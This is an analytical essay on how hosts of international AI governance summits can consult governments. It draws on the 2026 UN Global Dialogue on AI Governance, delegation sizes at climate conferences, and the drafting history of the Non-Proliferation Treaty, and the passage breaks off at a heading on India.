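A host can also choose its guests individually, as France did for the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7*, the G7 has no permanent secretariat, and the country holding the presidency decides whom to invite. France chose Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea as partner countries. The ministry said that they had contributed to the preparatory discussions since the beginning of the year, so they had a chance to influence the summit before their leaders arrived.

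When the French presidency announced four of the five guests in March (Egypt came later), its stated reason for the choice was to broaden support for correcting global economic imbalances, not AI, according to The Star's *G7 leaders' June summit to include India, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya* (2026). South Africa, a regular guest at earlier summits, was not among them. Its government said the French embassy had told it that the United States had threatened to boycott the summit if South Africa came, according to BizCommunity's *France Announces G7 Guest Nations With South Africa Absent Amid Geopolitical Sensitivities* (2026). This is South Africa's account of a private conversation, but if it is right, an indispensable participant can veto a guest for reasons unrelated to the subject under discussion.

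The G7 Research Group's *Participants* (2026) also lists Qatar, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates as invited countries, separately from the partners. The eight guests included a chipmaking state, a data-centre host and two very large markets, but no small island state, no Southeast Asian state and none of the countries that the UN classes as least developed. A summit host can find such gaps by writing down which clause it needs each guest government's view on. Some guests will prove to have been invited for other reasons, and some clauses will have no affected state among the guests.

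The UN commonly uses pairs of co-chairs, often one from a richer country and one from a poorer one. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the 2026 Global Dialogue. Co-chairs can approach governments that would distrust the host, and each may have contacts the other lacks. But they are supposed to be neutral, so a state that provides one may find it harder to argue for its own position.

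A pair of co-chairs that balances rich and poor countries can still be unbalanced in other ways. El Salvador and the EU, to which Estonia belongs, had both joined Pax Silica by the time the Dialogue opened. There is no sign that this affected the co-chairs' work, but a member of the rival Chinese-led organisation might have felt less at ease with them. If co-chairs publish a list of the governments they have met, others can see whether one side of such a divide is missing.

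For most summit texts, a combination of methods should work better than any single one. The host can send a few written questions to every government and use regional secretariats to remind those that have not replied. It can then reserve meetings for states with a large stake in a clause. The host can reasonably choose guests for those meetings by hand if it publishes its reasons.

### How much staff a delegation needs

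Inviting a state to a consultation achieves little if nobody in its ministry has time to respond. The best evidence on this comes from the UN and its climate negotiations, where researchers have counted delegates and speeches for decades.

*Equity and state representations in climate negotiations* (Schroeder, Boykoff and Spiers, 2012) studied delegations at the yearly climate conferences, known as COPs. According to the university's press release, *Call to modernize antiquated climate negotiations* (2012), 170 countries sent 757 delegates to the first COP in 1995, and 194 countries sent 10,591 to the fifteenth in 2009. The average delegation grew from between four and five people to about 55. Over the same period, small developing countries reduced their delegations, while most of the G7 and five large emerging economies enlarged theirs. The researchers suggested that countries consider capping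 the number of delegates.

Newer figures are less bleak for poor countries. Klöck and colleagues used the official participant lists for the eight COPs from 2015 to 2023. They judged that a delegation needs about 15 people to attend all the relevant meetings, talk to the press and sleep, though they admit that this threshold is rough. In an earlier survey, most negotiators from small island states had asked for fewer than 15, but observers had seen delegations of around 17 struggle to keep up.

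Thirty-one countries averaged fewer than 15 delegates, and 105 sent 15 or fewer, or none, to at least one of the conferences. By COP28 in Dubai, only 16 countries had delegations that small. Delegation size correlated more strongly with population (0.52) than with income (0.38). On average, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, one of the world's poorest countries, sent 298 people, while wealthy Liechtenstein sent five and Tuvalu, with about 11,000 inhabitants, sent 26.

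Some small delegations reflect a lack of interest. Kaya and Steuer Schofield, in *Which Countries Send More Delegates To Climate Change Conferences?* (2020), found that a country's interests, as well as its resources, help explain the size of its delegation. Vlcek (2023), in *Who cares about the UN General Assembly?*, reached a similar conclusion about the delegations that countries sent to New York between 1993 and 2016. Nigeria and Bangladesh sent large delegations, as did Norway and Switzerland. The Assembly's agenda grew from 120 items in 1946 to 335 in 2016.

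Head counts also include security guards, lobbyists and officials who never speak. Vlcek draws on Diana Panke, a political scientist who has studied how actively states take part in negotiations they attend. Data on 520 international negotiations show that states with equal speaking rights use them very unequally. The least active tend to be small states that have neither a regional group to rely on nor a government that can work out a national position in time. An extra delegate would not help such a state much if its ministry had sent no instructions.

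The figure of 15 does not apply to AI summits, whose declarations run to only a few pages, but the reasoning behind it still holds because the number of people a government needs depends on how many discussions take place at once. A ministry with one technology official could have followed one or two of New Delhi's seven working groups, but hardly all of them. A host that merges its working groups, or tells each government which two clauses affect it most, reduces the number of staff each government needs without having to fund travel.

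### Pooling staff

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), a group of 39 island and low-lying coastal countries, is the best-known example of small governments making up for a lack of staff. Wilkinson and Gmeiner (2025) write in *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight* that AOSIS helped shape the 1.5°C target behind the Paris Agreement, despite having no fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter.

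The Pacific members pool their negotiators across 13 themes, according to SPREP, the region's environment agency. For each theme, negotiators from several countries form a team led by one country and supported by a regional agency. The leads meet regularly during the talks to brief the others and ask for guidance. Fourteen Pacific island countries belong to the climate convention, so each needs to lead only about one theme and can still follow the other twelve.

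Pooling cannot replace expertise within each government, since somebody has to judge whether the lead negotiator's compromise suits the country. Experience and continuity help with that judgement. Klöck and Castro (2022) examined whether small and poor countries make up for low numbers by sending experienced negotiators, keeping the same team from year to year or adding delegates from outside government. When the team stays the same, members can specialise and follow different sessions in parallel. *Manoeuvring at the Margins*, by Jones and Deere Birkbeck, draws on the views of more than eighty trade negotiators from thirty small states and concludes that such states can decisively influence trade talks despite their constraints. However, negotiators may overrate their own influence.

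AOSIS members differ in wealth and geography, but rising seas threaten all of them, and this shared threat is an advantage that an AI group might lack. *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations* (2012) credits the alliance's early successes to its cohesion, and asks in its subtitle whether unity was giving way to fragmentation. Small states that use AI may all want cheaper access to models but disagree on whether to buy it from American or Chinese companies. They would probably do better to pool staff for a few shared concerns, such as incident warnings or testing in local languages, than to seek a common position on everything.

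### Practical help and its limits

Travel money is the most direct remedy. The UN climate convention has a trust fund that pays for two delegates from each eligible developing country at a COP, and three from each small island or least developed state. Klöck and colleagues calculate that the fund would have to quadruple its support to bring small island and least developed states to 12 delegates each, which they consider very unlikely. Travel money also does not help small, rich countries or supply officials who know the subject. AI summits need far fewer people per country, so a fund for them could be much smaller.

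Online meetings cost less and allow officials in capitals to take part. Diplomats at the United Nations Foundation's meeting asked for hybrid formats, along with clear timelines and predictable consultation cycles. But poor connections and time differences reduce the benefit, and delegates who join online miss the corridor conversations where governments often settle the wording, so online meetings suit the early questions better than the last week of drafting.

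Translation is easy to overlook because most diplomats read English, but the regulators and hospital managers they need to consult may not. Even translating into all six official UN languages would leave out Portuguese, which officials in Angola and Mozambique use. Translation also takes time, so a host should start the comment period when the translations are ready. Machine translation is good enough for background papers, but a lawyer should check the verbs in a draft commitment, since a careless translation can turn "should" into "must".

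A longer comment period helps when ministries need time to coordinate. With six weeks instead of two, a foreign ministry could consult the health and justice ministries and reconcile their answers. But the extra weeks will help little if no one in the government understands model evaluations. Announcing the dates several months ahead may help more than extending the comment period, because officials can then reserve time for the work.

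Governments can also share negotiators or train new ones. The European Capacity Building Initiative trained 22 novice climate negotiators from 18 countries at its 2024 Caribbean workshop (Sharma, 2024, *Caribbean Training Workshop Report*). The 2025 workshop had 16 negotiators from ten countries and included a mock negotiation (ecbi, 2025). Both workshops were small, and the benefit disappears if trainees soon move to other posts. A shared negotiator needs clear instructions on whose interests come first when the governments paying for the post disagree.

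Outside funding raises a similar problem. Foreign donors often support African participants at climate talks, and some attendees worry about donors influencing African priorities (Markiewicz, 2024). A host that pays for a delegate should let the delegate's government choose who attends, and should have no say in what the delegate argues.

### Who writes the briefing

Officials who are new to AI need someone to explain it, and whoever does so can influence the answers they give. Two weeks before the Global Dialogue opened, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published its *AI Fact Sheet for the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). To support delegations, it listed facts about recent advances in AI under the Dialogue's four themes. Such a sheet can be accurate and still favour one side through its choice of facts, and a ministry with no specialists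 would find it hard to tell what was missing.

Companies have their own ways to reach governments. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped launch a commission of about 44 members, including heads of state and executives. Tanner and colleagues list Rwanda, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo among the countries, and Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic among the companies. The commission's stated priority, the 2.2 billion people who remain offline, is sensible. But executives who want to sell AI services in these countries would be poorly placed to give neutral advice on a clause that restricts them. The summit host knows the draft best, but it isn't neutral either, because it wants as many endorsements as it can get.

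The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a better source for the shared facts. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and nearly half are from developing regions. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies when they presented its first report in July 2026, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. Governments that disagree about policy can therefore still start from the same report.

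Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued on the website Tech Policy Press that the report does not establish the panel's independence. Participants at the United Nations Foundation's meeting had called for clear rules on who writes and reviews the panel's work, for peer review and for an open account of why experts disagree. A host that uses the panel's findings should pass on the stated uncertainty along with the conclusions.

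The panel's schedule limits how much it can help with the Geneva summit. The next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, only a month before the summit. Until then, officials can use the first report and the short briefs the panel plans on AI and the environment, child safety, and how well governance instruments work. The brief on governance instruments should be the most useful for judging a draft commitment.

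A host could pay a university or a regional secretariat to write a two-page note on each important clause, because the panel will not tell Togo, for example, what a clause would require of its customs service. The note should explain what the clause would require, what it would cost, who supports it and the best argument for rejecting it. At least one author should be sceptical of the clause, and every government should receive the same note, with its funders listed on the first page. Someone who did not write the note should collect the replies, because people who have just explained a clause may find it hard to record objections to it fairly.

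## Running the consultation: questionnaires, regional meetings and drafts

Once governments have a fair briefing, the host can collect their views. It can start by asking an open question about the agenda, then send out a questionnaire, hold regional and online meetings, and talk to governments individually. After that, it can circulate a draft and finally publish an account of what it did with the comments. The UN used most of these channels before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Enough of the documents are public to show when a government could still have changed something.

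### How governments wrote the Dialogue's mandate

The Dialogue's remit came out of a negotiation among all UN members. In a letter of 28 February 2025, the diplomats chairing the talks sent governments an "elements paper", a list of points for a future text (United Nations, 2025). They had consulted member states on 17 January and 19 February and other groups on 18 February, and the paper covered only points on which they saw broad agreement. The blog post *AI governance cooperation* (2025) lists a zero draft of 19 March and five revisions by the chairs between 15 May and 1 August. The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, official web page).

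Governments seem to have used those months to take control of the agenda. The zero draft would have let two co-chairs identify the topics of each meeting, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy. The adopted resolution lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- gaps in capacity, especially in developing countries
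- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The Dialogue's main task is to host "open, transparent and inclusive discussions" for up to two days a year, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The meeting was to end with a co-chairs' summary rather than a negotiated declaration. The 2026 co-chairs, López of El Salvador and Tammsaar of Estonia, began consulting in January.

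### An open question about the agenda

A host that asks governments what the summit should cover and what it should leave out can learn of concerns that it would never have put on a form. The question fits on a page, and the answers can have more influence than anything governments send later, because the host has not yet committed to a plan. López and Tammsaar asked a good version of this question. According to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), López and Tammsaar invited suggestions on how to structure the Dialogue, which existing initiatives it should build on and what distinct value it could add. This gave governments a chance to say that there were already enough AI meetings.

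Answers to an open question are hard to compare, and the host may notice only those that fit its plans. An elements paper limited to points of broad agreement will also omit a concern that only three small states raised, even if a clause would affect those states most. The host could add a second list of points that few governments raised but nobody has answered.

Timing was the main difficulty in 2026. According to the South Centre's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the co-chairs asked for written contributions in a letter of 18 March and issued their draft note on themes and structure two weeks later, on 1 April. The reply from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, is dated April. A reply sent then could still affect the revised note, but the co-chairs had already drafted the outline. Governments that had joined the meetings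 earlier in the year had a better chance of shaping the first version. A summit host can avoid this problem by closing its open-ended consultation before drafting begins.

### The questionnaire

A questionnaire puts the same questions to everyone, so the host can count and compare the answers. The UN's form asked respondents to choose up to four of the resolution's seven subjects as priorities for urgent action and limited each written answer to 300 words, as the joint reply by CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian research centre and an international digital rights coalition, shows. The word limit makes the form manageable for a ministry with one technology official. It also reduces the host's reading, but 1,500 replies with five full answers each would still total 2.25 million words.

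In their replies, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. More than 500 of the roughly 1,500 submissions also asked for the process to continue after July, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency that helped to run the Dialogue.

ITU did not announce how many of the submissions came from governments, although the form had fields for respondent type and region. Aneja and Gupta report that civil society sent more than any other group. Even if every UN member had sent one reply, governments would have accounted for 193 of 1,500, or about 13%, and the real share was probably well below that. Aneja and Gupta find it striking that more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa, but those continents contain just over half of the UN's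 members and more than three-quarters of the world's people, so the share is roughly proportionate. It also includes every kind of respondent, so thirty replies from advocacy groups in Nairobi would raise Africa's share even if no African government had replied.

Because so few respondents are governments, a host has to report each group's answers separately. Suppose that 100 of 1,500 replies come from governments, and that 80 of those choose capacity-building and 60 choose safety. Of the other 1,400 replies, 700 choose capacity-building and 1,000 choose safety. The combined count favors safety by 1,060 to 780, which hides the governments' preference for capacity-building. The UN reported the groups' answers separately, and without that nobody would know that they disagreed.

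Ticking a box on a questionnaire requires no trade-off, so the host learns little about what a government would give up. A health ministry and a trade ministry in the same country may also tick different boxes, and the host sees only the answers of the ministry that replied. A government that prefers capacity-building is not necessarily indifferent to safety, since it could tick both. The host would learn more by asking governments to choose, with a question such as "If the text has room for only two of these, which two?"

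Some respondents also use questionnaires to promote their own work. The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental body, recommended that the Dialogue ground its work in robust evidence, then described its own AI Policy Observatory as a source of such evidence. The observatory may well be useful, but a host can discourage promotional answers by asking what respondents would change in the summit's plans.

### Regional and online meetings

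In a meeting, the host can ask follow-up questions and governments can respond to each other. If one country's minister says her region wants shared computing centres, a neighbouring country can reply that it would rather have cheaper electricity. A written reply from the regional group would probably have included both wishes or neither.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), written at New York University before most of the consultations, recommended regional meetings, open written submissions, hybrid formats and explicit targets for balance among participants. The co-chairs adopted much of this, holding thematic, regional and virtual consultations over six months. The UN's Economic Commission for Africa also posted the draft note with the papers for an African dialogue. This gives governments at such a meeting a text to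 criticise, which usually produces more usable comments than a general discussion of AI.

A regional meeting needs a venue, interpreters and, for many delegates, a flight, while an online meeting needs only interpreters and a reliable connection. But an online session at 10 a.m. in New York in April starts at 5 p.m. in Nairobi, 10 p.m. in Singapore and 2 a.m. the next day in Fiji. Holding it twice, twelve hours apart, would give every region a reasonable hour, though the chairs would have to work one late evening. The letter *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (published by Derechos Digitales, 2026), which 32 civil society groups sent to the co-chairs on 16 April, asked them to consider time zones and working days, and to provide documents in the UN's official languages, options for slow connections, and help with visas and travel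 costs.

The groups asked for background papers and guiding questions at least seven working days before each consultation, which suggests that some papers had come later than that. Even seven working days is short for a government that has to consult several ministries.

Meetings often fail because people read speeches at each other. The Center on International Cooperation warned against reducing the Dialogue to "two days of scripted national statements", and a regional consultation can have the same problem. A minister who has flown in for the day will want to announce his country's AI strategy, and the chair is unlikely to stop him. It helps to send participants a question beforehand that they can't answer by reading from a strategy document, such as which foreign test results their country's regulator would accept.

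A single regional meeting probably has little influence unless someone carries its conclusions into the drafting. Aneja and Gupta propose permanent regional processes with their own mandate and resources, which would set priorities over several years. The UN could try this because it runs the Dialogue every year. The AI summits, which lack a secretariat, would have to rely on bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN to keep a record of what governments said at the previous summit.

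### Talks with one government at a time

Governments are most candid in private bilateral talks. An official can admit that her country has nobody to run a testing programme, or that it would accept a clause it has criticised in public if the host found money for training. The host can also suggest a compromise without embarrassing anyone, and is most likely to learn in these talks, while there is still time to respond, that a government will refuse a text.

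Meeting each of 193 governments for half an hour would take about 97 hours, or nearly two and a half working weeks, not counting preparation and write-ups. Few hosts will do that, so they tend to hold bilateral talks with governments that matter to them or that ask for a meeting. These talks probably give a government more influence than any other channel, but outsiders cannot tell how much. López and Tammsaar acknowledged that bilateral discussions had informed their draft note, but did not name the governments involved. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) says that keeping all member states on board took careful political deliberation, including over the design of the thematic clusters. Some of that presumably happened in private, and a government that had only filled in the questionnaire would not have known what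 others were asking for.

A short written record can reduce the problem while keeping the talks private. After each talk, the host could send the government a two- or three-line summary of the government's proposals and ask permission to publish it, with or without the country's name. A government that refuses both options can still make its point, but the host should be wary of changing a clause for a reason it cannot disclose.

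### Circulating a draft

A draft shows governments what the host has understood, and they respond to it more precisely than to questions. It also narrows the discussion, because people correct its wording and seldom ask for a different structure. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* of 1 April grouped the seven subjects into four clusters (opportunities, divides, safety and human rights) and gave an hour-by-hour plan for both days.

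*Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times*, a report by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, records a meeting at which the co-chairs said that member states had received the draft well. This is weak evidence, because chairs normally say such things and a government with no time to read the draft does not complain about it. Comparing the draft with later documents is more informative. By May, the United Nations website had new titles for two clusters. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the final timetable for the first day, and the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* gives the one for the second afternoon.

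| Item | Draft note, 1 April 2026 | Later title or final programme |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle of the opportunities cluster | Societal, cultural and economic dimensions | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions |
| Subtitle of the safety cluster | Responsible and interoperable approaches | Interoperability and compatibility of approaches |
| Theme of the government plenary | Advancing inclusive and interoperable AI governance approaches | Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches |
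| Scientific panel's report | After the first government statements | Before them |
| Government statements, first morning | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Government statements, second afternoon | None | 1½ hours |
| Closing discussions open to all groups | Two sessions, 3 hours in total | One session, 1½ hours |

The four clusters and their order stayed the same. Both new subtitles follow the wording of the resolution almost exactly. This is a natural solution when governments dislike a chair's paraphrase, since nobody can easily object to words that the General Assembly has already adopted. In the safety cluster, this removed the word "responsible". The new theme of the government plenary puts the benefits of AI first, matching the priority governments had expressed in the questionnaire, although neither timetable gives a reason for the change.

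The new timetable favoured national statements. The 32 civil society groups had asked for at least half of the time to go to participants from outside government. Instead, the timetable cut an hour and a half from the closing discussions in which those participants could speak and gave governments the same amount of extra time that afternoon. Governments needed more time because 163 countries sent delegations and the draft had set aside only two and a half hours for their statements over the two days. Even if the draft's evening session on the first day also went ahead, governments had five hours in total, or less than two minutes per delegation. When the session opened on the second afternoon, the chair was still working through the previous day's list of speakers.

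Moving the scientific panel to the start let ministers hear the evidence before they spoke, but it may not have changed much, because most of them probably brought a finished text.

The co-chairs also gave others a small part in preparing the sessions. In May they invited applications to co-lead the four thematic discussions, each to be led by a minister or other senior government representative and a person from outside government. They received 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations, according to their letter of 8 June (United Nations, 2026). The co-chairs chose ministers from Gabon, Trinidad and Tobago, Costa Rica and Spain, none of which hosts a frontier developer. The Costa Rican minister shared the safety discussion with the head of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society body.

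The co-leads helped finalise the session programmes, opened the discussions and helped record the main insights. This gave them some influence over what the co-chairs would remember, but they had only four weeks to prepare, and the themes were fixed. A summit host that wants co-leads to affect a declaration should appoint them before the zero draft exists.

### Publishing what happened to the comments

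Governments that comment on a draft have little reason to answer next time unless they learn what happened to their comments. The simplest way to tell them is a table that lists each proposal, whether the host accepted it in full, in part or not at all, and why. The table takes a few days to produce if an official fills it in as the comments arrive, and weeks if someone has to reconstruct it later. An official who knows she will have to explain a rejection in public is likely to read the proposal more carefully, even though the table itself comes too late to change the text.

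Such an account can also be too polite to be useful. A government learns nothing from "The host considered all views carefully." But if a table names every objector, a country that depends on American chips or Chinese loans might prefer to stay silent. Grouping similar proposals and leaving out names on request would deal with most such cases.

The 32 groups asked the co-chairs for reports on the written and spoken contributions, explaining how the organisers had dealt with them and marking agreement, disagreement and open questions. The groups cited the UN's 20-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, which concluded in 2025, as a model for publishing written contributions online. Aneja and Gupta found that in August 2026 it was still unclear how far the suggestions would be used. Participants at a side meeting in Geneva, summarised in Global Network Initiative's *Governing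 AI Together*, thought that AI governance at the UN had succeeded in creating places to talk but had not shown how contributions shaped the results. Most of them had a professional interest in consultation and could be expected to want more of it. The public record supports them on this point, however, because it shows that the programme changed without showing whose comments changed it.

### What the co-chairs concluded

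The co-chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, two months after the meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government, though other counts are higher.

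López and Tammsaar identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that its opportunities are weighed against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills, connectivity and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
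3. Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
4. Governing AI takes cooperation between governments, companies and others, and the UN is well placed to bring them together because every state belongs to it.

Few delegations would oppose any of these areas. They also match governments' priorities more closely than those of the other respondents. Capacity appears in the first two areas, but safety, which most other groups had ranked first, has no area of its own and appears only as risks to weigh against opportunities. Perhaps governments agreed that AI should be safe but not on what that requires. The co-chairs may also have given governments' views more weight when judging what counted as convergence, which would be reasonable in a UN process but is worth stating openly.

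In their summary, the co-chairs noted that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". This may be the most useful sentence in the document for a host planning a declaration, because it indicates that a clause creating a new institution will meet resistance. It would be more useful if it identified which governments held which view.

The speeches fill part of that gap. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, compared several of them. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Türkiye, Japan or a group of states that promotes cooperation on capacity-building. The article concluded that governments are divided over the need for an approach based on human rights, even though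 the co-chairs listed human rights as an area of convergence.

Both could be right, because a government can accept a sentence on human rights in someone else's summary and still not use any of its two minutes on the subject. Japan has endorsed plenty of texts that mention human rights, so its silence in Geneva is weak evidence of opposition. Speeches are better evidence of what governments want than of what they would refuse. The scholars found one theme that ran through the speeches and might produce commitments, namely access to AI technology together with the ability to govern its use. Governments had put something close to this first in the questionnaire, and the agreement between the speeches and the questionnaire is more convincing than either alone.

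### Participation without commitments

The strongest criticism of the Dialogue is that almost the whole world took part and nobody promised anything. Aneja and Gupta, who work at the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab and welcome much of the process, write that it "remains exactly that: a dialogue". They argue that the UN can bring people together but lacks the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments or to hold powerful actors to account. Researchers and affected communities had already documented most of the harms under discussion, so there was no need for another forum to describe them. Aneja and Gupta add that participants seldom named the companies and governments responsible and said little about warfare or domestic surveillance.

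They also consider the absence of the United States a weakness. An agreement among the other governments on testing frontier models would not have covered the country where most of the leading developers are based. Better questionnaires would not have solved this, because the US government objects to global regulation itself.

The General Assembly had mandated a discussion. Governments spent half a year negotiating that mandate, and the co-chairs would have exceeded it if they had tried to extract commitments in two days. The Center on International Cooperation says that inclusiveness makes the process legitimate but also makes it harder to agree on substance. If the 163 delegations had been given a mandate to negotiate, they might have produced a weaker text than the summary, or no text at all.

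This reply shows that the co-chairs did not fail at their task, but it does not show that the task was worth the effort. Expectations also exceeded the mandate. At a press briefing in April, López said that the process aimed at tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. During the consultations, MAP-AI, a civil society project on public participation in AI governance, warned the co-chairs that the Dialogue as designed offered discussion and voluntary, non-binding commitments, and asked them to lay the foundations for accountability. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, have a harder task, because they must also hold talks among governments to agree on common understandings.

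The Dialogue is good evidence that a summit host can collect views from most of the world in six months, and that governments and other groups want different things. It offers little evidence on whether consultation improves a commitment, because there was no commitment to improve. Resolution 79/325 is a better test of that. Every UN member could take part in writing it, the text went through five revisions, and it passed by consensus less than six months after the zero draft. But it created only a scientific panel that makes no policy recommendations and a meeting with no binding outcomes. Governments probably would not have agreed so quickly to limits on what they or their companies could do.

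## Turning what states say into clauses

A host that asks governments to accept duties or limits should expect many of them to object to its first wording. It can often revise the clause so that more of them can accept it, instead of dropping it or keeping it unchanged and losing their support.

### Ways to change a clause

Suppose a first draft reads, "Each state will report missing AI chips to the exporting state within 24 hours." Comments from other governments might lead the drafters to make one or more of these changes.

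| Change | New wording | What it gains | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a benefit | Exporting states will speed up licences for states that report | A reason to report | The faster licences never come |
| Differentiating the duty | States with paper customs records have seven days until 2030 | Slower ministries can comply | Governments keep extending the date |
| Adding a right to information or help | A reporting state may ask for the shipping records | Customs officers can trace the chips | Nobody answers the request |
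| Narrowing the scope | The duty covers losses of 100 chips or more | Fewer trivial reports | Thieves take 99 at a time |
| Softening the verb | States will "endeavour to" report | Cautious governments can join | No report is ever late |

The added benefit is an example of issue linkage, in which drafters combine two subjects in one bargain so that each side gains something it wants. A state whose customs service looks for missing chips is mainly helping the exporting state, so it may want something in return. Differentiated obligations, such as the longer deadline for states with paper records, vary with a state's role or capacity.

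Each of these changes can make a duty workable or leave it with no practical effect. The most reliable check is to apply the new wording to a past event and list who would have had to act differently, and by when. If nobody would have, the clause has no practical effect, even if it uses a firm verb.

It also matters when an exception ends and who decides whether it applies. In the example, the extra time ends in 2030, and outsiders can check whether a country still keeps its customs records on paper. An exception for cases where reporting is "not feasible" would have no end date and would leave the decision to the government that has to report. Drafters who narrow a clause also need to know how much of the problem it still covers. If thieves usually take 20 chips at a time, a threshold of 100 chips would exclude most thefts.

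Softening a clause's verb does little harm if the original promise was impossible to keep. A government can't "ensure" that chips never go missing, but it can report a loss, and other states can check whether it did.

### What entered the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows how much other states can change a text that two powerful ones control. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, while the five that had tested one before 1967 may keep theirs. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the drafts and co-chaired the committee that discussed them, the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. The committee's eight non-aligned members were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt).

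Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, describes the successive drafts in *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999). The superpowers' drafts of 1965 had no article on disarmament and almost nothing on civilian nuclear energy. The identical drafts they presented on 24 August 1967 recognised a right to use nuclear energy peacefully, which Mexico and others had wanted. But these drafts mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and the other states then asked for more.

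| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty to help other states with civilian nuclear technology | Mexico, with support from Nigeria, Sweden and others | Partly accepted in Article IV |
| Access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions | Mexico | Accepted in Article V |
| A right to build explosives for peaceful purposes | India and Brazil | Refused |
| A separate article on disarmament | United Arab Republic, then Mexico | Accepted in Article VI |
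| Specific disarmament measures | India, Sweden, Mexico and others | Refused |
| A mention of nuclear disarmament and of an early end to the arms race | Sweden | Accepted in Article VI |
| Concrete disarmament steps within five years | Romania, a member of the Warsaw Pact | Refused |
| A right to leave the treaty if disarmament stalled | Sweden | Refused |

Article IV is a clear case of issue linkage. Jorge Castañeda, Mexico's representative, argued that states giving up their nuclear experiments should receive the scientific benefits of other countries' work. In the final text, parties promise "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those "in a position to do so" must cooperate in developing peaceful uses. A developing country could cite this when asking for a research reactor, but each supplier could decide whether it was in a position to help.

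In the 1960s, engineers hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosions, and Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered other states this service at a low price. According to Timerbaev, no state ever officially asked for it, because the explosions risked radioactive contamination and had no convincing use. Drafters who add a benefit to a treaty should find out whether any state is likely to claim it.

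On disarmament, the superpowers borrowed the structure of Mexico's draft but removed its list of measures. The result, with Sweden's amendments, commits all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the arms race at an early date and achieve nuclear disarmament. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries, 2015) explains that the other states accepted such vague wording because most of them feared the spread of nuclear weapons more than they resented the unequal treaty, so they could not credibly threaten to block it. Castañeda himself called the clause an "imperfect obligation" and told the committee that insisting on specific measures would amount to opposing any treaty at all.

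The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences gave dissatisfied states a place to complain. British officials planned to tell West Germany that the conferences would let other states "hold a pistol to the heads" of the nuclear powers. Alva Myrdal of Sweden asked what would follow if a review found progress unsatisfactory, but the treaty specifies no consequence. The 2026 conference failed, as the previous one had in 2022. Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, but several countries were prepared to block it in 2026, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*.

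Article VI is nearly empty by the test of past events, because the arms race continued after 1968 and nobody could show that a government had missed a deadline. It still helped win support for the treaty. Harries thinks that without it, governments would have found it very hard, perhaps impossible, to agree on a treaty that enough states would sign. It also gave later critics a legal argument. The International Court of Justice said in a 1996 advisory opinion that the nuclear powers had to conclude disarmament negotiations as well as begin them.

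### Why India stayed out

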